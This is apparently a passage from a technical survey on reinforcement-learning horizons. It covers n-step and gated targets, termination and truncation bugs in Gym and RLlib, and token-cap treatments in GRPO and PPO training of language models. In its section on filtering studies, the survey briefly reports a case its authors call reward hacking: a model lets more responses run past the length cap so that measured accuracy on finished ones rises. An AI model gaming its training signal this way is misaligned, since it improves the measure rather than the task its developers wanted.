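*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* reports experiments in which the benefits of longer targets far outweighed that drawback. One task is a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row, where in each state one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. One-step and 64-step learners had similar final errors on their own training targets, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones. In further experiments, agents trained on simulated robot tasks using logs of up to a billion steps,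 about a thousand times the usual size. None of four standard methods solved all four tasks. Switching one of these methods from one-step to *n*-step targets, with the same network, raised its scores substantially on many of them. Only a method that also splits the policy into a part that picks subgoals and a part that reaches them made real progress on all four, though it did not master them.

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an identity that explains why a critic with a small training error can still have a large value error. On a fixed path with a known final value, the critic's error at any state equals the sum of its one-step errors along the rest of the path. If these errors are independent and have a typical size of 0.1, they add up to about 6 over 4,000 steps. Using 16-step targets reduces the number of errors in the sum by a factor of 16 and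 the accumulated error by a factor of 4, to about 1.6.

But each logged action inside a target adds its own shortfall, and shortfalls do not average out. By Xu and colleagues' approximate formula, if logged actions are on average 0.001 worse than the agent's own, 16-step targets have a total error of about 4, still better than 6. If they are 0.01 worse, the error is about 38. The success of *n*-step targets in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* also depends on logged actions being nearly as good as the agent's own, and the paper acknowledges that its methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short segments of the log.

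Even with a good log, learning can fail if the critic cannot distinguish the states it has to connect. In a third counterexample by Nidadala and Guthi, the first action leads to one of two separate chains of states, but the learned features represent both chains identically. As in their earlier example of a hidden choice, the visible segments give the learner no basis for picking the better action. Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if any policy that looks the same as the best policy in all visible segments of length H earns the same return. Their proofs concern constructed cases and don't measure how often real logs lack this property.

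### Choosing where each target stops

The best length for a target varies from step to step, because a log mixes good and bad actions. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) gives a grid example in which the log contains two mediocre routes and the best route combines part of each. With targets fixed at three steps, the square after the best route's first move gets a negative value, because the logged route through that square hits a penalty two moves later.

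Their method, VAST, learns a function G(s, s⁺, k), the reward the agent can expect to collect between state *s* and a later state s⁺ exactly *k* steps away. The value target is the largest available total

G(s, s⁺, k) + γᵏV(s⁺)

over all reachable later states and all *k* up to a limit. Zheng and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to a single value function. That does not guarantee correct values in a random environment, because the maximum also covers lucky outcomes. If an action has a 1% chance of reaching a state worth 100, the formula counts the chance as worth almost 100. On 50 simulated tasks, VAST matched or outperformed methods with fixed-length targets, with the largest gains on long and complex tasks.

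Xu and colleagues instead decide at each logged action whether the target should continue. Their target is

Yₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γcₜ₊₁[Yₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

which has the same form as the GAE recurrence, with a gate *c* in place of λ. The gate is 1 if the critic rates the logged action at least as highly as the best of several actions sampled from a model of the log, and 0 otherwise. Earlier theory guarantees the correct values for a learner with a separate value for every state and action, as long as *c* never exceeds the ratio between the new policy's probability of the action and the old policy's. Xu and colleagues show that their gate is a limiting case of this rule. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

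On six groups of simulated robot tasks, the gated method reached an average success rate of 74%. Fixed eight-step targets reached 49%, and Long-horizon Q-Learning, which keeps one-step targets but penalizes values that conflict with longer stretches of the log, reached 62%. These scores follow a million steps of training on the log and then a million on live experience. After the log alone, the gated method's success rate was 40%. Using the same 16-step windows without the gate did worse on average than either one-step or eight-step targets, which is good evidence that the gate matters. Although the windows were 16 steps long, 77% of the gated targets stopped after one step, 17% stopped after two, and none went beyond six. The gate also depends on how the critic ranks actions. If the critic undervalues an action whose reward comes late, the gate closes there, and earlier actions get no credit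 for that reward until training corrects the critic's estimate.

*MINT* (Han, Cho and colleagues, 2026) randomly decides where a target stops in agents that learn from a replay buffer of old experience. If the current policy is less likely to take a stored action than the policy that recorded it, the target continues with a probability of 1 minus the ratio of the current probability to the old one. Otherwise it stops. For example, if an action was 80% likely when it was recorded and is 20% likely now, the target continues with a probability of 75%. This is the opposite of Retrace, an established method that keeps more of a target when the policies agree. MINT's targets are one step long when the data are fresh and get longer as the data age.

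Han and colleagues prove a limit on the noise in the targets when the critic is already correct, but only for an idealized version of the rule that requires knowing the environment's transition probabilities. They also prove conditions under which the idealized and practical versions converge while the policy stays fixed. Whether the rule improves a policy that keeps changing is an empirical question, and the results are mixed. On 11 simulated control tasks, the typical score was 0.457, compared with 0.366 for one-step targets and 0.284 for ten-step targets. On Atari games, the average score was 0.512 of the human level, up from 0.465 for a published baseline, but the median fell from 0.313 to 0.152. In one test with learned critics, shuffling the stopping points among targets did not reduce accuracy, so part of the benefit may come from mixing lengths. The configured maximum length had little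 effect on the actual length. In one set of control tasks, raising the maximum from 5 steps to 50 increased the average from 3.9 to 4.8.

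## Software errors and their effect on benchmark results

The formulas for targets and advantages require the reason an episode stopped and the state it stopped in. For years, the field's standard software made it easy to lose both. The resulting errors change the targets without crashing the program, so the agent trains with a shorter horizon than its configuration file implies, or with values from another episode.

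### One flag for two endings

Before version 0.26, each call to `step` in Gym returned an observation, a reward, a done flag and a dictionary of extra information. The done flag meant only that the environment needed a reset, so programmers had to check the dictionary's `TimeLimit.truncated` entry to find out whether a time limit had ended the episode. The Farama Foundation found that many implementations ignored this entry and treated every ending alike, which it attributes to missing documentation.

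Tutorials spread the mistake. On 21 July 2022, the Foundation's developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only the one from TensorFlow Agents handled termination and truncation correctly. Google had designed that library's discount-based interface because of this problem. The sample is tiny, but newcomers were most likely to copy from these pages.

Version 0.26 replaced the done flag with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. Developers had suggested less disruptive changes, such as a true-or-false done flag that also carries the reason for the ending. The Foundation rejected this for the same reasons it rejected the discount-based design. Old programs now fail at once because they unpack four values from `step`, which now returns five. A programmer can still write `done = terminated or truncated` and use `done` as before.

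`terminated` and `truncated` can both be true on the same step, such as when a robot falls on the last step the time limit allows. The future value is then zero, and code that checks only `terminated` handles this correctly. Other cases depend on the environment author's judgement. The Foundation counts leaving a marked area as truncation if the boundary is a physical restriction and not part of the task. The learner then bootstraps from a state just outside the boundary, where the critic has no data.

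Some code still confused termination with truncation after the single flag was replaced. sash-a (2023), in *[BUG] Fix termination vs truncation mixup*, reported the problem in Mava, a library for training several agents together, whose code checked only whether a step was the last of its episode. In PureJaxRL, a library for fast training on graphics processors, the environment software tracks truncation but the PPO code doesn't use it, according to the GitHub issue *PPO Implementation Ignores Time Limits*. One commenter replied there that handling time limits properly does not usually make a significant difference to performance. According to the same discussion, the correction doubles the size of the stored observations.

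Code with a single flag can still produce the right target. One option discussed in *[Feature Request] Proper TimeLimit/Infinite Horizon Handling for On-Policy algorithm*, a discussion of the Stable-Baselines3 library, is to add the discounted value of the final state to the last reward and leave the done flag unchanged. In the earlier one-step example, the reward is 1, the starting state's value is 5, the final state's value is 6 and γ = 0.9, so the last reward becomes 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. The termination formula then gives an advantage estimate of 6.4 − 5 = 1.4, which is correct for a truncation.

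### Resets that replace the last state

That workaround needs the value of the state where the episode stopped, but the software may already have replaced that state. Training programs usually run many copies of an environment in parallel and restart each copy automatically when its episode ends. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) explains Gymnasium's modes for these restarts.

In same-step mode, the environment resets in the call that ends the episode. That call returns the first observation of the new episode and puts the last observation of the old one in the extra information as `final_obs`. A program that uses the returned observation as s′ therefore bootstraps from the wrong episode.

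Using the first observation of the next episode as s′ has no effect at a termination, because the mask multiplies the value of s′ by zero. It also has no effect in code that treats every ending as a termination, and Towers notes that such code does not need `final_obs`. The error can therefore appear when a programmer corrects the older mistake of treating time limits as terminations. Changing (1 − done) to (1 − terminated) turns on bootstrapping at time limits, but the program then bootstraps from the start of the next episode unless it also fetches `final_obs`.

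In the pay-now example with a delay of 60 steps, episodes of 50 steps and γ = 0.99, an episode in which the agent paid stops in a state worth 1.81, so paying is worth about 0.09. Suppose the next episode opens with a new offer, which is worth 0.094 at best. If the code uses that value instead of 1.81, the target for paying falls to −1 + 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.094, or −0.94. The agent then learns to decline, much as it would if the code set the future value to zero and the target were −1.

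The error is much smaller if the states at the cutoff and the restart have similar values, as when a walking robot is upright in both. Burda and colleagues bootstrapped across restarts deliberately in their curiosity experiments.

In next-step mode, the default for Gymnasium's own vector environments, an environment resets on the call to `step` after its episode ends, and that call returns the first observation of the new episode. A program that stores every call therefore records a transition that never happened in the task, from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. A critic trained on this transition learns that the old episode's last state leads to a new start. Correct code bootstraps from that last state at a truncation, so the wrong value can still reach the old episode indirectly. Towers's sample code records which environment copies have just finished and skips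 their next transition.

Programmers can also disable automatic resets and restart each copy themselves, which can be slower. The modes differ in how many calls to `step` an episode takes, so training code has to be written for a specific mode. Gymnasium's vector environments used same-step resets in versions 0.x, so a program written for those versions has to be changed to run correctly with today's default.

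Even the right state may need to be rescaled, because many programs use an environment wrapper to rescale observations before passing them to the critic. In Gymnasium 1.1, several of these wrappers did not support same-step mode because they would have left `final_obs` in its original units. Another environment interface, gxm, returns the observation that would have followed a truncation in a separate field, `true_next_obs`.

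### A termination flag set one step early

RLlib is the reinforcement learning library of Ray, an open-source framework for distributed computing. In late 2025 a user asked on Ray's forum about a PPO bug in a two-step task. The agent moves from state A to state B, acts again, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0 and a critic that estimates B's value as 0.95, the target for A should be 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94, but RLlib's code returned 0.

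Before computing its targets, RLlib adds a row to the end of each episode to hold the critic's value of the final state.

| Row | Reward | Critic's value | Marked as terminated | RLlib's target | Correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 0.95 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Extra row | 0 | 0.95 | yes | 0 | not used |

The target calculation sets the critic's value to zero in every row marked as terminated. This is right for the extra row, which stands for the finished task, but wrong for B, where the agent still has an action to take and a reward to collect. The calculation treats B itself as the end, although B was marked because the action taken there ended the episode. White's three-state chain illustrated the same confusion between a state and a transition.

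In a task whose only reward comes at the end, PPO with λ = 0 then learns a policy for just the last step. The user gives an example in which the agent can quit at A for nothing or continue through B to C, where the next action earns 1. Under a random policy, the values of A, B and C should be 0.49, 0.99 and 1, but with the error they settle at 0, 0 and 1. The critic therefore estimates the value of continuing from A as 0, the same as quitting, although it is worth 0.98.

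With a larger λ, the step before last correctly receives the observed share of the final reward, λ, but not the remaining 1 − λ, which should arrive through the critic's value of B. If the final reward is the only one, the critic's values for all earlier states settle at λ times their correct level. At λ = 0.95, the values are 5% too low, which people are unlikely to notice in a learning curve. In a task with a reward at every step, the loss is even harder to see because it affects only the last reward. The error disappears at λ = 1, which is the default for PPO in Ray's published source code.

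An automated assistant wrote the forum's first reply and called the code's behaviour a "known subtlety". The user asked whether this was a hallucination. Later code review settled the question when a Ray maintainer, who had first suspected a different part of the program, agreed with the correction proposed in *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation* (MatthewCWeston, 2026).

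The proposal also corrects an error that affects targets even when λ = 1. RLlib marked the extra row as terminated in every episode, whether or not the task had ended. In the maintainer's test, the environment counts from 0 to 10 and gives a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 1. One batch of 16 steps contained a complete ten-step episode and the first six steps of another. The step taken at a count of 5 had a target of 4.90 in the complete episode but 1.00 in the unfinished one, because the code had counted all reward after the cut as zero. At a count of 0, the targets were 9.56 and 5.85, respectively.

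The unfinished episode stopped only because the batch was full, not because it had reached a time limit, so the batch size was shortening the agent's horizon. Another user commented that the bug "seems to massively affect our performance" and that collecting complete episodes helped.

V-trace, an advantage estimator that RLlib uses in another algorithm, applies the termination mark to the following state's value and appears to need the old arrangement, which delayed the correction. MatthewCWeston therefore suggested a switch that selects the right marks for each method. The proposal was still open in early February 2026, and the release notes for Ray 2.54.0, 2.55.0 and 2.56.1 (July 2026) do not list it among the RLlib fixes. A correction can enter a release without appearing in the notes, so the surest way to check an installed version is to run the two-step task and the counting task and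 look at the targets.

Deleting the extra row does not fix the problem, because the row holds the state from which the code should bootstrap when an episode stops midway. In *What is the purpose of AddOneTsToEpisodesAndTruncate?*, a user who saw no need for the row reports removing it and finding that the calculations seemed to work. With λ = 1, they would work for episodes that terminate.

### Why the same mistake can be trivial or severe

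The reply about PureJaxRL and the comment about RLlib concern the same mistake, treating a cutoff as the end of the task, but they disagree completely about how much it matters. Much of the disagreement may be due to how often cutoffs occur. The robot that earns 1 per step forever, with γ = 0.99, has a correct value of 100. If the critic cannot observe the time and the code sets the future value to zero at every cutoff, the critic's estimate settles at the following levels.

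| Steps between cutoffs | Critic's estimate, λ = 0 | Critic's estimate, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91 | 90 |
| 200 | 67 | 57 |
| 24 | 20 | 12 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 4.4 |

An error that occurs only at a 1,000-step time limit lowers the critic's value estimates by about a tenth. If it occurred every 24 steps, the fragment length that Rudin and colleagues used for their walking robots, it would lower them by 80% or more. The error may therefore have no visible effect on a standard benchmark when it is confined to time limits, but the same line of code cuts the horizon to a few steps when it runs at the end of every fragment.

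Advantages depend on differences between values, so a uniformly low estimate does not by itself make the policy worse. The policy gets worse when an action's benefit comes after the cutoff. A robot that spends two steps regaining its balance gets credit for the next 998 steps in one case and for as few as six in the other.

### What 250,000 trained agents showed

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of such details in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They built a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices, checked that it could reproduce earlier PPO results, and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid).

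They varied the choices one group at a time, drawing settings at random within the group and keeping everything else at a competitive default. They trained three agents per combination for one or two million steps and tested them on 100 episodes every 100,000 steps. An agent's score was its average undiscounted return over all these tests, so it reflected both learning speed and final performance. They judged each setting by the 95th percentile score among the combinations that included it, which is roughly the best result a user could expect after trying 20 combinations.

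The discount factor γ was one of the most important settings. A value of 0.99 did reasonably well on every robot, but Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend tuning it for each task. They treat γ as a tuning device because they take the real goal to be the undiscounted return. A λ of 0.9 worked well on all five robots, and further tuning brought at most modest gains. GAE and V-trace performed about equally well, and both outperformed fixed-length targets.

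Choices unrelated to the horizon also had large effects. Giving the policy network's last layer smaller initial weights raised the score on Humanoid by 66%. A comparison of two algorithms from different libraries can therefore reflect such details more than the algorithms.

### Parallel environments and short fragments

Adding more parallel environments sharply lowered scores on some of the robots. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to shorter fragments, since their program divided a fixed number of steps per update among the environments. With the defaults of 2,048 steps and 256 environments, each fragment was 8 steps long. Doubling the number of environments would shorten each fragment to 4 steps without changing γ or λ.

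In such short fragments, λ no longer has its usual meaning. When only *n* steps remain, estimates that need more than *n* observed rewards cannot be computed, so the recurrence gives all their weight to the *n*-step estimate, bringing its total weight to λⁿ⁻¹. For the first action in an 8-step fragment at λ = 0.95, the 8-step estimate gets 70% of the weight, compared with 3.5% under the original formula. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) identifies a side effect of cutting GAE off at a finite horizon, calls it "tail-mass collapse", and proposes a simple fix.

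The number of parallel environments, which most people choose for speed, can thus affect how far an agent's sampled evidence extends. Adding environments still shortened training time when enough processors were available, so the drop in score may be acceptable. Keeping the fragment length constant while adding environments would require collecting more steps per update. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the number of steps per update also affects scores considerably, and they recommend tuning it.

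Frame skip changes the horizon in the other direction. With a frame skip of 2, the environment repeats each action for two simulator steps and adds up the rewards, and the discount per decision is γ². The objective's horizon stays the same in simulator steps, but an 8-decision fragment now contains 16 simulator steps of reward. Skipping every other frame improved scores on two of the five robots, possibly because each fragment covers a longer stretch of observed reward, though the agent also has fewer decisions to learn.

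Andrychowicz and colleagues varied γ together with frame skip, time-limit handling and the learning rate, while keeping λ at 0.95 and the fragments at their default length. They varied λ and the number of environments in a separate experiment. Their results therefore don't show whether the best γ would change if agents observed 100 rewards before bootstrapping. The earlier calculations suggest that it could, because with 8-step fragments everything beyond the eighth step depends on the critic.

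### Why correct time limits made no difference

In the same study, special handling of time limits had no visible effect on scores, and Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that it is unnecessary when the limit is large. By contrast, Pardo and colleagues' agents did far better with bootstrapping when training episodes were short. The studies used different time limits, corrections and scoring methods, and each difference makes an effect harder to see in Andrychowicz and colleagues' larger study.

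All five robots had a limit of 1,000 steps. As in the pendulum task, a deadline at γ = 0.99 changes the true value of a steady reward by more than 5% only during the last 300 steps, which is 30% of a full episode. Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping with much shorter training episodes, in which the deadline affects every step. Agents that fall early never reach the limit. In the study's comparison of policy losses, the 95th-percentile score on Walker2d was 565, and that task gives a reward of 1 per step just for staying upright. Even good agents must therefore have fallen well before step 1,000 in many test episodes, particularly early in training.

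The correction was also weaker than bootstrapping from the state after the last step. The program set the last action's advantage to zero, which removed the training signal for that action only, and used the critic's current value of the last recorded state as that state's own target. Earlier steps could bootstrap from this value, so the program no longer treated the limit as the end of the task.

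For the robot that keeps walking, whose state has a value of 100, the last action's advantage is 1 − 100 = −99 if the code treats the time limit as a termination. The correction gives 0, and so does bootstrapping, since 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. If the last action instead tips the robot into a fall, lowering the next state's value to 10, bootstrapping gives 1 + 0.99 × 10 − 100, or about −89, which discourages the action, while the correction still gives 0. This difference affects only one action per episode, so it probably explains less than the length of the time limit does.

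The scoring could not have measured the largest benefit that Pardo and colleagues found. Test episodes ended at 1,000 steps, as training episodes did, so an agent that could hop for a million steps would have scored no better than one that fell at step 1,001. Diving at the end of an episode could even raise the score. Averaging over all of training also dilutes differences that appear late, and the harm from ignoring time limits appears late.

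The null result is good evidence that users who want a high score on these five benchmarks can ignore the issue, but it provides little evidence about agents that have to keep working after the training limit. Even with long episodes, the result does not always hold. Rudin and colleagues saw clear gains from bootstrapping at time-outs in episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

### The discount factor and episode caps on Atari

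Atari benchmarks usually combine a fairly low discount factor with a very long episode cap. An agent that chooses an action every fourth frame makes 15 decisions per second, so γ = 0.99 gives it a nominal horizon of about 7 seconds of play. A five-minute cap allows 4,500 decisions. Treating the cap as the end of the game changes the value of a steady reward by more than 5% only in the last 20 seconds, or 7% of the episode.

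With γ = 0.999, the nominal horizon is 67 seconds, and the same mistake affects the last 200 seconds, about two thirds of the episode. Raising γ to give later rewards more weight can therefore turn a harmless shortcut in the code into a serious error, even though the shortcut itself hasn't changed.

The cap on episode length affects scores even when it barely affects learning. An agent that scores steadily and never loses its last life earns six times as many points under a thirty-minute cap as under a five-minute cap. A weaker agent that dies after three minutes gets the same score under both. Raising the cap therefore widens the gap between the two agents without changing either policy, so published Atari scores are comparable only if the caps match.

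### A critic that knows the deadline

The studies so far treat the time limit as an interruption that the critic should see past. Tucker and colleagues take the opposite approach on similar robot benchmarks and build the deadline into the critic. They point out that an agent near the end of an episode can only collect a small return, but that most critics give a state the same value at any time. Their critic produces two outputs for each state, r̂(s) and V̂′(s), and combines them as

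V̂(sₜ) = (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ) · r̂(sₜ) + V̂′(sₜ)

where T is the last step of the longest possible episode. The first output is in effect a prediction of the average reward per step, and the sum in brackets is the discounted time left. The second output corrects for anything particular to the state.

For the robot that earns 1 per step, the network only has to learn that r̂ is 1 and V̂′ is 0. The formula then gives the correct values for a task with a deadline, from 63.4 with 100 steps left down to 1 at the last step. A critic that receives the time as an input can represent the same curve but has to learn its shape from data. In the comparisons by Tucker and colleagues, the formula did better than adding time as an input.

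TRPO is a policy gradient method that preceded PPO. Over five training runs per task, TRPO with the horizon-aware critic outperformed both ordinary TRPO and versions with an additional baseline, a quantity subtracted from the advantage estimate to reduce noise. The policy did not need to observe the time.

Several papers had reported large gains from baselines that depend on the action as well as the state. Tucker and colleagues measured the sources of noise in the policy update and found that errors in the critic contributed much more noise than such a baseline could remove. They then examined the published code to find out where the gains had come from.

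The code for one method, Q-Prop, rescaled some terms of the update but not others, which introduced a bias that the paper did not describe. When Tucker and colleagues rescaled all the terms, Q-Prop did no better than plain TRPO on the robot tasks. The comparison behind a second method's reported noise reduction of up to six orders of magnitude used a poorly trained critic, and an ordinary baseline achieved about the same reduction. A third method lost its advantage in the robot experiments after Tucker and colleagues corrected two critical faults in them.

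Unlike the reset and flag errors, these deviations improved the scores. A bias that stabilizes learning can be mistaken for a better algorithm, and researchers have little reason to search for faults in code that produces good results. Tucker and colleagues acknowledge that the errors came to light only because the original teams had published their code.

Their gain from a horizon-aware critic is compatible with the null result of Andrychowicz and colleagues, although both used simulated robots with fixed time limits. The correction in the larger study changed how the final step was handled, but the critic's estimates still did not take the time step into account. The horizon-aware formula lets the estimate change at every step, which matches how the benchmark scores the agent. It suits a task with a real deadline, or a researcher who wants the best score within the limit. For a robot that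 has to keep walking after step 1,000, it would train the critic to predict almost no future reward just before the limit, which is the mistake that bootstrapping at time limits avoids.

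## Language models: token limits and training without a critic

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When developers train the model on its own responses, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The episode terminates when the model produces a special end token. The only reward usually arrives at that point, for example 1 if the answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Developers commonly set γ to 1, so the objective gives this reward full weight however long the response is. The horizon can still shrink through the advantage estimate or the treatment of responses that reach the length cap.

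### One score for every token

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Response *i* gets the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and every token in the response gets this same number. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system built on GRPO, uses the same formula. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token of a correct response then gets +1.73 and each token of a wrong one gets −0.58.

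This formula gives rewards the same weight at any distance, so each sampled return covers the whole response. In the pay-now example, a response that contains both the payment of 1 and the later reward of 2 has a total of 1, whether 50 or 20,000 tokens separate them. GRPO therefore makes paying more likely as long as the later reward falls within the response, without first needing a critic to learn the connection.

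The drawback is that a decisive step and a pointless digression in the same response get equal credit. Only averaging over many responses can separate them. Credit also stops at the end of the response, so the formula has no term for what the user does next. The reward can still depend on later events, as when a grader runs the finished code against tests.

The original version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens within each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token response. As a result, long failures are only weakly discouraged, although the weighting doesn't change which consequences count. *DAPO* reports that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, and gives every token in the batch equal weight instead.

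### Why λ = 0.95 fails on long responses

PPO does use a critic, and its usual setting of λ = 0.95 gives a window of 20 tokens when γ is 1. The final reward's direct weight for a token n steps before the end is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.6% at 100 steps and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000. Credit for nearly all of a long response therefore depends on the critic alone.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found two reasons why that critic is wrong. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with ordinary PPO, its responses quickly became much shorter and its scores fell. Response length did not affect the grader's scores, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

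One cause was the common practice of initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and gives low scores to unfinished text, so the critic predicts a higher value as the response gets longer, and almost every token looks like an improvement. With λ = 0.95, a value estimate that rises by 0.001 per token produces a spurious advantage of up to 0.02. The bias was greatest for the earliest tokens, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to this pattern.

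The other cause was that the critic's training target used the same λ. The final reward therefore barely entered the targets for early tokens, and the critic had to learn those values from its estimates for later tokens. With a table of values and λ = 0.95, the pay-now agent needed five payments to learn a 50-step dependency, and a 10,000-token response is 200 times as long.

VC-PPO first trains the critic on the real outcomes of responses from a frozen policy. During the main training, the critic continues to use λ = 1, while the policy keeps λ = 0.95 to limit noise. On AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%, all with an 8,000-token context. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%.

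Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. The AIME scores were 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The drop at λ = 1 suggests that noise still matters for the policy. They argue that using different values of λ for the policy and critic adds no bias, but their derivation removes only the critic's estimate for the current state. Estimates for later states remain in the targets, and errors in them still bias the update whenever the policy's λ is below 1.

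Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the policy's λ depend on the response length *l*:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

They set α = 0.05, so the window is always 5% of the response. A 1,000-token response gets λ = 0.98 and a 10,000-token response gets λ = 0.998. They removed the parts of the method one at a time and measured the score on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per question.

| Version | Score |
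|---|---|
| Full method | 60 |
| Without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without separate λ values for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without pretraining the critic | 11 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Even at λ = 0.998, the final reward has a direct weight of only 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the first of 10,000 tokens. Early tokens still get credit through the critic, which now learns from real outcomes. This fits the table, where changing the critic's training matters more than widening the window. The full method also outscored DAPO, which reached 50 from the same base model without a critic.

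### Three treatments of the length cap

Every training run caps the length of a response, and a response that reaches the cap has no final answer to grade. As with robots, the right way to treat the cutoff depends on whether the cap is part of the task. A language model has an advantage over a robot without a clock because its input contains everything it has written, which shows how much of the cap it has used.

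When a response is cut off at the token limit, developers can score it as a failure, drop it from the loss, or bootstrap from a critic's estimate of how it would have ended. Suppose a model can solve a problem by a short method that always finishes and is right 50% of the time, or by a long method that is right 80% of the time but runs past the limit in 40% of attempts.

If cut responses count as failures, the long method succeeds in 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of attempts, compared with 50% for the short one, so training favours the short method. If training ignores cut responses, the long method's success rate is 80% and training favours it instead. Bootstrapping gives the same result if the critic correctly values an unfinished attempt at 0.8. Scoring cut responses as failures is correct when users will impose the same cap. When the cap exists only to save computing time, scoring them that way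 teaches the model to avoid long methods that would have succeeded.

Some responses run over because the model is repeating itself and would never have stopped. The treatments then have different merits.

| Treatment | Sound reasoning that needed more room | Endless repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Score as a failure | Becomes less likely | Becomes less likely |
| Drop from the loss | No direct lesson | No direct lesson |
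| Bootstrap | Depends on the critic's forecast | Less likely if the critic recognizes it |

GRPO has no critic to bootstrap from, so most published comparisons cover only failure scores and dropping, which researchers call overlong filtering.

### Why studies of filtering disagree

*DAPO* argues for filtering out truncated responses instead of penalizing them. Its plain GRPO run, which penalized them, scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, and filtering raised the score to 36%. The paper's explanation is that penalizing a response only for its length can mislead the model about whether its reasoning was sound.

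DAPO also introduced a gradual length penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then falls linearly to −1 at the 20,480-token cap. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer that takes 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 after the penalty. The model still gains from a late correct answer, but it gains more from an early one. Adding this penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. DAPO added its techniques in only one order, so the size of each gain may depend on which techniques were already in place.

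He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, reached the opposite conclusion about filtering. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of thought, with an initial cap of 8,000 tokens per response. At first, about 40% of responses hit the cap. The success rate is the chance of finishing multiplied by the accuracy of finished responses, so training can improve it by raising either factor. During the first 100 steps the model mainly learned to finish, so overall accuracy rose even though accuracy among finished responses fell sharply.

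They then compared three treatments. For a group of 16 responses with 5 correct, 5 wrong and 6 cut, the advantages are as follows.

| Treatment of cut responses | Correct | Wrong | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as 0 | +1.48 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Count as 0 in the group average, but drop from the loss | +1.48 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Leave out of both the average and the loss | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The advantages of the ten finished responses sum to about +4 in the first two rows and 0 in the last, so leaving cut responses out completely creates no overall pressure to finish. In the experiment, this treatment made finished responses more accurate, but more and more responses reached the cap and overall accuracy fell. He and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking, meaning that the model improves the measured quantity without doing the task better.

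In tests with a 32,000-token limit, which few responses reached, all three treatments gave the same accuracy. Scoring truncated responses as failures had the advantage of making responses shorter. In the main training run, which used this scoring, average response length in the 32,000-token test fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy stayed similar. After the training cap was raised to 16,000 tokens, length and accuracy immediately began to increase, so the short cap had made the model briefer without removing its ability to use more tokens.

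In a third study, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Zihan Liu, Zhuolin Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with different token caps. At each stage, they compared filtering out responses that exceeded the cap with penalizing them. Filtering helped clearly at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the cap. It helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. They then gave the models from the last stage twice the training cap.

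| Test | Filtered, 32,000 tokens | Penalized, 32,000 tokens | Filtered, 64,000 tokens | Penalized, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

Even with the penalty, the model still benefited from being allowed to exceed the cap. The AIME differences are small, given that Zihan Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of a single 2024 score at 0.7 points, but the programming gap is larger, at about 3 points. These results contradict the conclusion of DeepCoder, an earlier project, that filtering helps models generalize to longer responses.

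*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Zihe Liu, Jiashun Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering out cut responses helped substantially at a cap of 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. At the lower cap, more of the cut responses were ordinary reasoning that needed more space, so a penalty for being cut is mostly noise. Cut responses at the higher cap were more often repetitive text that would not have ended, and the penalty is mostly deserved.

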